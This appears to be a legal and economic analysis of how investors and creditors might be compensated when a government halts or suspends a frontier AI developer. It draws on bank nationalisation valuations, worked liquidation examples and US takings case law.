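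The shareholders relied on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal applied principles that the European Court of Human Rights had developed in cases including *Holy Monasteries v Greece*. Under these principles, a government that takes property must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights, but it does not always have to pay full value, and national authorities have some latitude in deciding where the balance lies. The High Court said the exclusion of public support from the valuation was "not a fact; it is an expression of policy", so shareholders could not ask a valuer to overturn it. The Supreme Court refused them permission to appeal.

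These rulings would be a weak precedent in the United States. The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to pay full market value, without the same latitude to pay less. An American court might still decide that value created by public loans was never the owner's property, but it would have to do so on different legal grounds.

### The dispute over "withdrawn"

The courts had decided that Parliament could require the assumption of withdrawal, but they had not settled exactly what the assumption meant. More than 440 former shareholders challenged Caldwell's valuation in the Upper Tribunal, where the investment firm Harbinger Capital Partners presented most of the arguments. Harbinger held an interest in £277 million of preference shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders.

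Northern Rock's balance sheet shows why the word mattered. In February 2008 the bank had assets of about £106.3 billion and liabilities of £104.7 billion, which left £1.6 billion for shareholders. It owed about £25.3 billion of those liabilities to the Bank of England.

Caldwell read "withdrawn" to mean that Northern Rock had already repaid the Bank in cash by selling assets just before nationalisation. Buyers in February 2008 would probably have demanded a discount on such a large and hurried sale. At a hypothetical discount of 10 per cent, Northern Rock would have had to sell assets with a book value of £28.1 billion to raise £25.3 billion. The £2.8 billion loss would have wiped out the shareholders' £1.6 billion and left the company £1.2 billion short. Even a discount of about 6 per cent would have left shareholders with nothing.

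Harbinger mainly argued that "withdrawn" meant only that the Bank had demanded repayment. On that reading, the loans would have been among the company's debts in the hypothetical administration, and the administrator could have taken as long as five years to sell the assets. Harbinger's experts expected the sales to pay creditors in full with interest, repay the preference shares and leave a little for ordinary shareholders. As an alternative, Harbinger proposed treating the loans as repaid with assets at their book value. That would have reduced both sides of the balance sheet by £25.3 billion and left the £1.6 billion unchanged before the rest of the valuation.

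The Act's wording gave Harbinger some support, because it described withdrawal as occurring "by the making of a demand for repayment or otherwise". Caldwell replied that assistance continues until the loan is repaid, even if the lender has demanded repayment. He also said that nobody could force the Bank to accept assets at a book value they might not fetch. In October 2011, the Upper Tribunal agreed with his interpretation, found that he had applied it in a "reasonable and professional" way, and left the value at nil. The Court of Appeal upheld the valuation in 2013 (Brick Court Chambers, *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation*, 2013).

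The Tribunal could not substitute its own figure for Caldwell's, and it could send his valuation back only if his decision was unreasonable or he had misunderstood the Act. If he had misunderstood it, the Tribunal could direct him to start again on the correct reading. Shareholders therefore had a better chance of changing the result by arguing about the meaning of one word than by disputing what particular mortgages were worth.

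### How far the instructions decided the result

| | Banco Popular | Northern Rock |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the valuer | Single Resolution Board, shortly before the failure | Treasury, about six months after nationalisation |
| Valuation date | Day of the resolution, 7 June 2017 | End of 21 February 2008, just before the transfer |
| Public support | Valuer disregarded any extraordinary support | Valuer assumed that existing support had gone and no more would come |
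| Time to the confirmed figure | 2 years 9 months | 2 years 7 months |
| Time to the 2023 and 2013 rulings | 6 years 5 months | About 5 years 2 months |
| Compensation paid | None | None |

The instructions mattered in both cases, but more clearly in Northern Rock's, where Parliament had largely determined the result before Caldwell examined any mortgages. The bank's shares had a positive market price on the day of the transfer, but investors were pricing a bank that still had public support. Parliament required the valuation to exclude that support, and Caldwell interpreted this to mean that about a quarter of the balance sheet would have to be sold at once. Because equity was only 1.5 per cent of assets, shareholders were unlikely to be left with anything.

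Deloitte had more to estimate at Banco Popular, because the rule required it to assume an insolvency but did not fix how long the liquidation would last. Choosing between 18 months and seven years changed the estimated losses of unsecured creditors by billions of euros but made no difference to the investors who were claiming. A different rule might have changed the result for those investors. If it had required Deloitte to value the bank with enough liquidity to stay open, their arguments about solvency would have been relevant, and the Board could not have set them aside.

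British law set the valuer's assumptions in advance for more than one nationalised bank. The tribunal in *Bradford and Bingley Applicants v Peter Clokey as the Independent Valuer* described one such scheme. A legislature writing a compensation rule for a halted AI developer could also set assumptions, for example by telling the valuer to assume that the halt order was already in force.

But the British courts' reasoning would not readily justify such an instruction. They let Parliament exclude the value of public support because the government had provided that support and could have ended it at any time. A developer that funds itself does not owe its value to emergency state loans. Excluding that value would deprive investors of something they had financed themselves, so the government would need another reason, such as the danger posed by the models.

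## Choosing the baseline for a solvent AI developer

A promise to pay investors what they would have received in liquidation is ambiguous when a halt order caused a solvent AI developer's liquidation. The valuer could assume either that the order was made or that it was not, and shareholders would argue that without the order the developer would not have been liquidated.

The valuer could therefore use any of three baselines. Under baseline A, there is no halt and the company carries on as a going concern. Under baseline B, it goes into liquidation, but a buyer can lawfully use its models. Under baseline C, it goes into liquidation with the halt order in force.

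### One company under each baseline

Take an invented developer with $40 billion in cash. Its equipment is worth $20 billion to the working business and would fetch $12 billion at a sale. Its models are worth $150 billion in use, $30 billion at a sale and nothing under a ban. It owes $10 billion to lenders with a lien on the equipment and $15 billion to bondholders. If it closes, its cloud provider will also claim $30 billion in damages for capacity the developer had agreed to buy. Ignoring the trustee's costs, the baselines work out like this:

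| $bn | A: no halt | B: models saleable | C: order in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Equipment | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Models | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| Total assets | 210 | 82 | 52 |
| Secured lenders receive | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bondholders receive | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Cloud provider's damages | none arise | 30 | 28 |
| Shareholders keep | 185 | 27 | 0 |

Under C, $42 billion remains after the secured lenders, and unsecured creditors are owed $45 billion, so they receive 93 per cent.

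Suppose the order stays in force and Chapter 7 pays exactly the amounts in the last column. A guarantee based on C would then cost nothing. One based on B would cost $30 billion, the sale value of the models, with $27 billion going to shareholders and $3 billion to creditors. One based on A would cost $188 billion, of which creditors would still get only $3 billion. In this example, paying creditors in full is cheap, and the choice of baseline mainly affects how much shareholders receive.

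An industry-wide halt makes creditors' losses much larger. The cloud provider would struggle to find another customer for its capacity, so suppose its damages rise to $80 billion. Unsecured creditors would then share $42 billion among claims of $95 billion and receive 44 per cent. Bondholders would get $6.6 billion instead of $14 billion, although their bonds and the company's assets are the same. Paying all unsecured creditors in full would now cost a further $53 billion. The secured lenders might lose money too, because several developers would be selling similar equipment at once.

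Judging by Anthropic's accounts, real claims could be larger still. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and that most of its cloud agreements were noncancelable. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) puts its disclosed computing and infrastructure commitments at about $900.9 billion. Providers' damages would be well below that total, since they would save some costs and find some other customers. But damages of 15 per cent would come to about $135 billion, more than the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. It has since raised more than $100 billion by selling shares.

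### Paying for the business as it was

Baseline A measures what the owners actually lost. Nobody has to imagine a liquidation that would never have happened.

The objection is that most of the $185 billion is expected profit from an activity the government has just judged too dangerous, and taxpayers would be paying shareholders for it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that the value of AI businesses depends on the spread of a technology that even its developers say could cause worldwide harm.

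The limits of insurance strengthen the objection. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a developer can neither insure against the worst outcomes nor pay for them itself, the public carries part of the risk without being paid for it, and the developer's market value is higher than it would be if the company bore the whole risk.

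A valuer could make some allowance for this within baseline A. Without the order, the harm that officials feared might have occurred, and the company might have had to pay for it. If there was a one-in-five chance of damages awards totalling $100 billion, the valuer should deduct $20 billion and put the shareholders' stake at $165 billion. But the valuer would then have to estimate the risk that the company and the government disagree about. The deduction would also leave out any harm that no court would make the company pay for.

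The objection is more persuasive when the government had better reasons for its order. The Commerce Department withdrew its June directive against Anthropic within three weeks. Anthropic had said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026). The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it is hard to argue that the public had judged its profits too dangerous when officials let it resume earning most of them so soon. Congress could reserve baseline A for orders that a court later finds unjustified, so that shareholders would have to win an argument about safety before anyone valued their shares.

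### A buyer who may not exist

Baseline B keeps OLA's liquidation standard but excludes any loss of value caused by the halt order. Creditors in the example are paid in full. Shareholders receive only what a buyer would have paid for the models at a closing-down sale, so the government does not pay for many years of hoped-for profits.

A buyer would be hard to identify, since an order like those in the FRONTIER Act would bind the buyer too. In an industry-wide halt, every American company able to run the model would be under the same prohibition. A foreign buyer might offer a good price, but a government that considered a model too dangerous to run at home would be very unlikely to allow its sale abroad. The valuer would therefore have to invent both the sale and the legal conditions that allowed it.

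Congress would also have to decide how many of the order's effects the valuer should remove. Suppose the valuer removes all of them in the industry-wide example. The provider could then have rented its capacity to other developers, so its claim falls from $80 billion back to $30 billion, and shareholders are again entitled to $27 billion. The provider has already received $35.4 billion from the actual liquidation, more than the $30 billion it would have received in the hypothetical one, so it gets no compensation for the $44.6 billion of its actual loss that is still unpaid.

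If the valuer restores only the sale price of the models and leaves the damages at $80 billion, unsecured creditors with claims of $95 billion would share $72 billion. About $25 billion of the compensation would go to the provider, the rest to bondholders and none to shareholders. A legislature would be unwise to leave this choice to the valuer, given the litigation over the word "withdrawn" at Northern Rock.

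### Leaving the order in place

Copying OLA's wording would produce baseline C, because it removes only the receiver's appointment from the comparison. One argument for C is that people who own or lend against a model know that the law may change. A trustee could not sell a right to use something that nobody may use. C is also the easiest baseline to calculate, since the valuer can value the models at zero.

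C would still protect creditors from an expensive receivership. If the receiver spent $10 billion of the cash on guarding the weights and closing down services, unsecured creditors would receive $32 billion instead of $42 billion. If an ordinary trustee would not have spent that money, the guarantee would pay them the missing $10 billion.

However, it would not cover the loss caused by the halt itself. The order reduces the value of the models from $150 billion to zero before the valuer starts work, so the comparison excludes that loss. A broader order also reduces the guarantee. In the example, unsecured creditors are guaranteed 93 per cent if the government stops one developer and 44 per cent if it stops them all.

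OLA has another rule that would fit a solvent developer badly. Under section 5390 of the U.S. Code, the FDIC can recover certain payments that an insolvent company made on old debts during the 90 days before the receivership. The statute presumes that the company was insolvent throughout those 90 days, which is reasonable for a financial company close to default. If the same rule applied to AI developers, a receiver could demand back $1 billion that a supplier had received two months before a surprise order. The supplier would then have a $1 billion claim worth 93 or 44 cents on the dollar. It could use the defences available in ordinary bankruptcy, and could presumably try to prove that the developer had been solvent, but the presumption would put it at a disadvantage.

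Congress could measure creditors' losses against A and shareholders' losses against C, at a cost of $3 billion in the single-company example and $53 billion in the industry-wide one. The main objection to A is much weaker for creditors, because they had agreed to a fixed return and had no share in the profits from a dangerous model. Congress would then need to define who counts as a creditor. Anthropic, for example, raised money through convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. Noteholders who expected a halt would have good reason to remain creditors.

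### What model weights are worth

The result in the example depends heavily on the figures of $150 billion and $30 billion, and a real valuer would find both hard to estimate. The cost of training an equivalent model is one guide, but it falls as chips and methods improve, and a developer can spend a great deal on a model that few people want. The valuer could instead forecast the profits from selling access to the model, after paying for computing and staff. Actual sales of weights would be better evidence, but there are few to compare because leading developers usually sell access and keep the weights.

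A buyer who acquired only the weights at auction would also lack much of what makes them profitable, because the developer's customers might not come with them. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, attributes the company's strength mainly to Claude Code, its programming tool, which customers have built into their software and compliance systems. The note estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, while switching costs last longer.

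jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, is more pessimistic about a model that the government has taken from its developer. The essay, by a former member of a frontier lab's technical staff, predicts that such a model would lose its place among the best within a quarter. Within a year it might be worse than models that skilled hobbyists could run themselves.

If models lose value this quickly, baseline B depends heavily on how long the imaginary trustee has to sell them. Suppose the $30 billion sale price falls at the same rate as PitchBook's benchmark lead, and everything else keeps its value. With the same sale periods that Deloitte tested for Banco Popular, the result would be:

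| Time until sale | Models fetch ($bn) | Shareholders keep ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 30 | 27 |
| 18 months | 3.8–10.6 | 0.8–7.6 |
| 3 years | 0.5–3.8 | 0–0.8 |
| 7 years | 0–0.2 | 0 |

A longer liquidation raised more money at Banco Popular, but here it raises less, and after seven years B gives almost the same result as C. A rule based on B would therefore need to set a short sale period or a single valuation date.

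A model's price need not fall as fast as its benchmark lead. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) points out that Fable 5's test scores did not expire during its suspension. A model loses its lead because competitors improve, so it would probably hold its value longer if the government had also halted them. But foreign developers might continue, and buyers would still doubt whether they could ever use the model.

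### Staff who can leave

A developer's value in use also depends on its employees, whom nobody can sell. According to jhallard, a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. Much of what they know is not written down, and they can move freely between labs because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. At the end of September, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and, on thezvi's figures, more than $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee.

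Under baseline A, the valuer would assume that the staff had stayed. Under B, many of the best might have left before the auction, and a competitor could hire them instead of bidding for the weights. This is partly why models worth $150 billion in use might sell for $30 billion. A competitor would also gain some of what the shareholders lost, unless the halt had stopped it too.

These predictions come from one insider's thought experiment, so a valuer would want evidence of how many people had left and where they had gone. jhallard also expects the labs to depend less on individual researchers as they automate more of their work. If that happens, more of a developer's value would survive a sale, and the gap between A and B would narrow.

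### A price that already includes the risk of a halt

A stock-market listing gives the valuer a price for the working business, but that price can change sharply within a day. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 18, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar rights, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Even without the options, that fall from open to close reduced the company's value by about $190 billion, slightly more than the total value of the invented developer's shares. Congress could reduce this problem by using the average price over several weeks, ending before news of the order first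 became public.

The price would also reflect what investors expect the government to do. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the June restrictions and warned that similar actions could follow, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan counts possible nationalisation among the company's political risks. During the June suspension, Roytburg asked in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026) whether a valuation near $1 trillion fully reflected the government's willingness to switch off the company's main product. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told her that investors should have seen government intervention coming.

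Suppose the hypothetical developer's shares would be worth $185 billion if no halt could happen. Investors think there is a 10 per cent chance of a permanent ban that would leave them with nothing, so they pay only $166.5 billion. If the ban comes, the valuer must choose between these figures. Someone who bought at the lower price has already received a discount for taking the risk, so an award based on $185 billion would be a windfall. But if the valuer always uses the lower price, the government could reduce its bill by threatening a halt for months before ordering one. jhallard expects threats to lower valuations before officials seize any chips.

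The compensation rule itself affects the price. Let P be the price today and R what shareholders would receive after a ban. Ignoring interest and any extra return investors want for bearing risk:

P = 0.9 × 185 + 0.1 × R

Under C, R is zero and P is $166.5 billion. Under B, R is $27 billion and P rises to $169.2 billion. If the government promises to pay the market price from just before the ban, and investors fully believe it, R equals P and the equation gives a price of $185 billion, with no discount for halt risk. A valuer therefore cannot tell how much halt risk has lowered a market price without knowing what compensation investors expected.

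The June suspension gives a rough idea of how investors respond to an actual order. Oninvest reported that a futures contract tied to Anthropic's expected listing fell by about 4 per cent on the news, then rose above its earlier level while both models were still offline. If a permanent ban would have wiped out shareholders, a four-percentage-point increase in its probability would cause a 4 per cent fall. Traders may also have been thinking about lost sales or a delayed listing. The order was also limited, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that its other models would stay available.

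FutureSearch forecast Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing, both before and after the order. Its median forecast rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, which it attributed to SpaceX's successful listing. Its 10th-percentile forecast fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government withdrew the order. Both the futures and the forecasts suggest that the order had little effect on Anthropic's expected value, though the forecasts show a greater chance of a very bad result. Neither can be used to measure the discount investors were already applying before June.

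### A suspension that ends

For a temporary halt, it also matters whether the valuer may use hindsight, which the European rule forbids. On June 18, FutureSearch forecast that Fable 5 would most likely return around July 22 and might stay offline until the end of January. It returned on July 1. A valuation without hindsight could therefore have compensated Anthropic for several weeks of losses that never happened, whereas a valuer allowed to use hindsight could rely on the actual dates.

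Even then, the valuer would have to separate the suspension's effect on sales from other causes. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter, according to Khaleej Times. The blogger thezvi considered this slow by the company's standards and pointed to unpopular models, Fable's data-retention rules and stronger competition from OpenAI. The same revenue figure would also reflect the loss of any customers who left because of the June order.

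A suspension can be costly even if the company resumes all its business, because models earn less as they age. If a model's earnings halve every six to 12 months, a suspension lasting the 135 days that the FRONTIER Act allows before a first renewal would eliminate between 23 and 40 per cent of its remaining earnings. If this applied to the whole $150 billion in the example, the loss would be $34 billion to $60 billion. Customers who find it hard to switch would reduce the loss, and so would new models released after the suspension.

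Investors would receive nothing for this loss under baselines B and C. Creditors would still receive their money on time, and the shareholders would own a company worth at least $125 billion, far more than the $27 billion they would keep under B. The loss would count only under A. But if the developer ran out of cash during the suspension and went into Chapter 7, its creditors and shareholders could immediately claim under B, even if officials lifted the order a week later.

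## When a ban or suspension requires compensation

Congress could write any of these baselines into a statute. Without one, a halted developer would have to sue under the Takings Clause, and courts seldom require payment when an owner keeps its property and an order only forbids its use.

### The tests for a regulatory taking

In 1870 the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause covered only "direct appropriations" of property. It reasoned that a wider reading would stop Congress from changing a tariff or declaring war. In 1922, in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon*, the Court accepted that a regulation can also be a taking if it "goes too far". *TakeTok*, a 2024 comment by Marien in a University of Chicago law journal, describes how courts then struggled to decide when a regulation had gone too far.

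The current test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), a dispute over building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. A court weighs three factors: the regulation's economic impact on the claimant, how much it interferes with the claimant's "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. The Supreme Court called this an ad hoc, factual inquiry and set no thresholds. According to Marien, the Court last applied the three factors in 1987, so lower courts have had little guidance since.

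The third factor is the vaguest. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes it as whether a rule resembles eminent domain, the government's power to force owners to sell it their property, and calls the factor's meaning "often mysterious".

Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that removes every economically viable use of a piece of land is normally a taking, without any need for this weighing. The rule is narrow, and the Court remarked that a landowner who lost 95 per cent of the value might still receive nothing. The Court also distinguished land from personal property, meaning everything other than real estate. Because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, it said, the owner of personal property should know that "new regulation might even render his property economically worthless".

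A model is not land, so this remark is a serious obstacle for a developer that wants automatic compensation, though it may not be a permanent one. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat land and personal property differently when the government physically takes them. Marien thinks the opinion's language went further than its holding, but accepts that the distinction still applies to regulations.

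Judges have disagreed about applying the total-loss rule to trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that forced them to disclose their formulas. According to Musser, one judge held that disclosure destroyed the secret completely and applied the total-loss rule. Another thought the rule covered only land, but found that the law failed the Penn Central test anyway. The companies won, though no single reason had majority support.

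A court would therefore probably apply Penn Central to a halted AI model, even if the ban were permanent.

### Businesses that lost their main activity

The nearest wartime precedent is a 1942 War Production Board order closing gold mines, described in the Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956). It required "non-essential" mines to stop all operations except the minimum needed to keep them safe and accessible. Anyone who disobeyed risked a fine or prison, and the owners lost the right to mine and sell gold for as long as the order lasted.

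The Court of Claims ruled for the owners, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The government had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines or their equipment. It wanted to save equipment and manpower for essential war uses. Marien notes that the justices were openly reluctant to treat wartime regulations as takings, because war requires strict control of almost all resources.

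A halt order would leave a developer in much the same position as the gold mine owners. The developer would keep its weights and chips but be unable to use them, and under the AI Kill Switch Act it would have to keep the weights safe at its own expense. The precedent is less useful to the government in peacetime because it arose during a war. But the mine owners received nothing even though nobody thought their business was dangerous, so a developer halted because of a threat to life might find it harder to justify compensation.

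The danger of the activity was central to *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*. The owners had built a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to reprocess spent fuel from nuclear power stations. In 1977, before the plant had a licence to operate, President Carter halted commercial reprocessing, which separates plutonium that could be used in weapons. The owners sued for $500 million under the Tucker Act.

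The plant's owners lost, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States In Opposition* records that they asked the Supreme Court to review the February 1988 judgment of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears federal takings cases. Lawyers usually summarise that decision as saying that the owners had no protected right to use the plant in a way that endangered public safety, and that they had built it knowing they might never get a licence.

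A supplier brought the companion case. The Federal Circuit's *Nl Industries, Inc., Plaintiff-appellant, v. the United States, Defendant-appellee* (1988) describes the elaborate and costly fleet that NL had built to transport spent fuel to Barnwell. The halt made the fleet useless, and NL received no compensation either.

Allied-General is probably the worst of these precedents for an AI developer. The owners made a huge private investment, encouraged for years by official policy, in a technology that a president then decided was too dangerous. But the nuclear industry already needed licences when they built their plant, whereas nobody needs a federal licence to train a frontier model, and developers have been selling such models openly for years.

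Two later Federal Circuit decisions are usually read as depending on whether the claimant had lost any property. In one, Huntleigh, a company that screened passengers and baggage for airlines, lost its business when Congress gave that work to a new federal agency after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The court held in 2008 that the government had made the company's contracts pointless but had not taken them over, and that an expectation of staying in business was not property.

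The owner of American Pelagic had refitted an exceptionally large ship to catch mackerel and herring in the Atlantic, and had federal permits to do so. Congress then cancelled the permits and set size limits aimed at that one ship. The trial court awarded compensation, but the Federal Circuit reversed in 2004 because nobody had a property right to fish in federally controlled waters. The owner had lost only a permission that Congress could withdraw.

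An AI developer has a better answer to this objection than either company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned a pesticide maker's data, the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects intangible property if state law does. Musser explains that model weights can qualify as trade secrets, although they probably cannot be copyrighted because a mathematical process, not a human author, produces them. Training a model also does not use a publicly owned resource such as a fishery.

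Huntleigh would still limit the developer's claim to property, such as its weights and chips. Expected sales would count only to the extent that they raise the price a buyer would pay for the weights. A ban also wouldn't reveal the developer's trade secrets. The tobacco companies would have lost the secrecy of their formulas as soon as Massachusetts published them, whereas a developer could use its model again if officials lifted the order.

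### Claimants who won

The best-known federal case in which investors won is *Cienega Gardens v. United States*. Owners of low-income housing had taken out federally insured 40-year mortgages. The terms let them repay after 20 years, leave the programme and charge market rents. As that date approached, Congress blocked early repayment.

In 2003 the Federal Circuit held that the government had taken four owners' property under the Penn Central test. Lawyers usually attribute the result to the owners' severe financial loss, their reliance on an express right to repay, and the unfairness of making a small group pay for affordable housing that the whole public wanted. In 2007 the same court sent similar claims back for reconsideration, with the loss to be measured against the property's value over its whole life. This made such claims harder to win.

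Monsanto also relied on a promise. For part of the period in dispute, a statute had guaranteed that the Environmental Protection Agency would keep the company's data secret, and the Supreme Court held that the agency had to compensate Monsanto if it used that data to approve competitors' products. Monsanto's claim was much weaker for periods when the law gave no such guarantee.

No AI developer is known to have a federal promise that it may keep operating its models. If the government wrote such a promise into a procurement contract or a licence, perhaps to persuade lenders to finance a data centre, the developer's position would be much closer to that of the housing owners.

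### One model or the whole business

The economic impact of a ban depends on what the court compares the loss with. The hypothetical developer in the discussion of baselines had models worth $150 billion in use and total assets worth $210 billion. Suppose its best model accounts for $90 billion and the government permanently bans only that model.

| Property used for the comparison | Before ($bn) | After ($bn) | Loss |
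|---|---|---|---|
| The banned model | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| All the developer's models | 150 | 60 | 60% |
| The whole business | 210 | 120 | 43% |

The developer would choose the first row and the government the last. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a similar dispute about two adjoining pieces of land with the same owners. The majority decided that neither side could draw the boundary artificially to suit its case, and that courts should ask whether a reasonable owner would expect the law to treat the holdings as one property. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, would have relied on the boundaries set by state law.

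Under the majority's approach, the government probably has the better argument, which is that all the models should be counted together. Developers usually build them with the same staff, chips and data, and customers often buy access to several under one subscription. A developer could put each model's weights in a separate special-purpose vehicle, but a court following *Murr* would look at how the business worked, and an arrangement made mainly to improve a future takings claim would probably fail.

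It is less clear that a court should also count cash and buildings. A company with $40 billion in the bank loses as much when it loses a model as a company with $1 billion that loses the same model. But if a court does count everything, a rich developer will find it harder to prove a severe loss than a poor one. For example, Anthropic's other models stayed on sale in June, so even a permanent version of the directive would have been far from a total loss for the company.

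If the order covered all the invented developer's models and their successors, the loss would rise to 71 per cent of its assets. That is large, but still below the 95 per cent loss that the Court in *Lucas* said might not be enough for compensation. The figure could be higher for a company with little cash and few assets other than its models.

### Whether renewable orders are temporary

Courts also treat time as part of the property. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a planning body had barred landowners near Lake Tahoe from any use of their land for 32 months. The Supreme Court refused to apply the total-loss rule. According to Marien, the Court reasoned that the owners had lost the use of their land for only part of its existence, and that the land kept some value because the ban was certain to end.

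Under the FRONTIER Act, nine renewals after the first 135 days would bring the total shutdown to 945 days, slightly less than the landowners in *Tahoe-Sierra* had waited. On a simple reading of that case, a developer could be shut down for more than two and a half years without an automatic right to payment, though it could still argue for compensation under *Penn Central*.

The developer would reply that a model is much less durable than land. If the model's earnings halve every year, a 32-month suspension destroys 84 per cent of its remaining earnings, and if they halve every six months, it destroys 98 per cent. The landowners could still build after the ban, but the developer would get back a model that few people wanted. This is a good reason not to apply *Tahoe-Sierra* mechanically, though the government would answer that the developer could release newer models once the order ended.

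Uncertainty about renewal also helps the developer, because each order has an end date but nobody can say when the last one will expire. A court might regard the first 135 days as temporary but become more sceptical after several renewals, especially if the Secretary repeated the same finding without new evidence. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no end date, so the government would find it harder to argue that the company was certain to get its model back.

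The government could still owe compensation after lifting the order. Lawyers generally read *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) to mean that once a regulation has amounted to a taking, the government must pay for the time it was in force, even if it later repeals the rule. That decision covers only what the government owes after a court has found a taking, and *Tahoe-Sierra* makes it difficult to show that a short suspension is a taking.

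### What investors could reasonably expect

The Monsanto decision gives courts a way to judge a company's expectations, and Marien divides it into three situations. A company that knows about a regulation and voluntarily accepts it cannot complain about it later. A company in an industry that has long attracted public concern and heavy regulation should expect more regulation, even of a new kind. But a company may expect the government to honour a specific right that the law has given it.

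Frontier AI falls between these situations. Public concern is intense, but significant federal regulation has barely begun. A developer that trained its main model before 2026 could argue that nobody had ever shut down a commercial American model and that Congress had passed no law allowing it. That argument is much weaker after the June directive, and a developer that invests after Congress authorizes shutdowns will hardly be able to make it.

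Developers' own warnings would count against them, including the one in Anthropic's prospectus about further restrictions and executives' statements over the years about possible disaster. A government lawyer could argue that a company that warned the public about catastrophe could not reasonably expect to go unregulated. The company might answer that it expected safety rules, perhaps strict ones, but not a ban. Courts have no settled way of deciding how specific the expected regulation must be.

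Marien has proposed a test to defend the law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or face an American ban. A court would first ask whether the government had pursued similar ends in the past, and then whether this particular business should have expected the method it used. National security has justified trade restrictions for centuries, and the order to sell TikTok works much like an import ban. Marien concludes that ByteDance had no reasonable expectation of avoiding the order, so even a complete loss of value would not be a taking.

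Part of this argument would apply to American AI companies. Marien says that a domestic company doing business abroad should also expect serious regulation, and the United States has long restricted exports of software and advanced chips. The June directive was an export control, so it fits the argument well. The argument does not extend to a ban on serving Americans, because a company that expects to lose foreign customers has no particular reason to expect to lose domestic ones. ByteDance could also recover some of its investment by selling, which the developer of a halted model could rarely do.

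Relying so heavily on history is also a problem because, if earlier restrictions make later ones foreseeable, the government can reduce what it owes by restricting more businesses. Marien answers that the alternative would be absurd, because the government would have to pay companies whose products threatened national security whenever a ban removed all their value. This argument is persuasive for a hostile foreign service, but less so for an American company whose model officials praised or bought a few months before they banned it.

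### The character of the order

This factor usually favours the government when it only forbids a use. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a rule giving union organisers access to farms was automatically a taking because it let outsiders onto the land. The Court left restrictions on use to the *Penn Central* test. A halt order that stops a model from running, without giving officials the weights or the servers, is a restriction on use.

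How broadly the order applies could still matter. An order covering every model above a danger threshold looks like ordinary safety regulation. If the order names one company while rivals go on selling models with the same abilities, it looks more like making a few owners pay for everyone's safety, which counted against the government in *Cienega Gardens*. Anthropic made the factual part of this argument in June when it said that people could reproduce the jailbreak on other models. But in *American Pelagic*, a law aimed at a single ship required no compensation because the court found no property interest.

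Until *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), a developer could also have argued that an unnecessary order was a taking because it did not substantially advance a legitimate public purpose. In that case, the Supreme Court removed the test from takings law and said it belonged to due process. A developer whose model was harmless would therefore have a good reason to ask a court to cancel the order, but that alone would not entitle it to compensation. If Congress wants to compensate investors for mistaken halts, it will have to say so in the statute.

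### Stopping what was never lawful

The government's most complete defence is that the owner never had a right to do what the order forbids. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer claimed compensation after Kansas banned the making and sale of beer. The Supreme Court held that banning a use of property is not a taking if valid legislation declares that use "injurious to the health, morals, or safety of the community". The Court added in *Reinman v. City of Little Rock* (1915) that a city may ban a business even if it would not be a nuisance in every setting.

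*Lucas* narrowed this defence for cases where a landowner loses all of the land's value. A legislature cannot avoid payment just by declaring the use harmful, but must show that the state's existing property and nuisance law already prohibited it. The older cases have more force for other kinds of property, and Marien would have courts consider them when deciding what an owner should expect. Musser adds that governments can sometimes take property without payment in an emergency, and that states have traditionally had more freedom when they protect public health. No court has decided how far either principle covers AI.

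The question is now before judges in California, although the cases do not involve compensation. On November 12, 2026, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want an order barring the companies from further developing products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and say the companies are creating a public nuisance (broadly, a harm to the health or comfort of the community).

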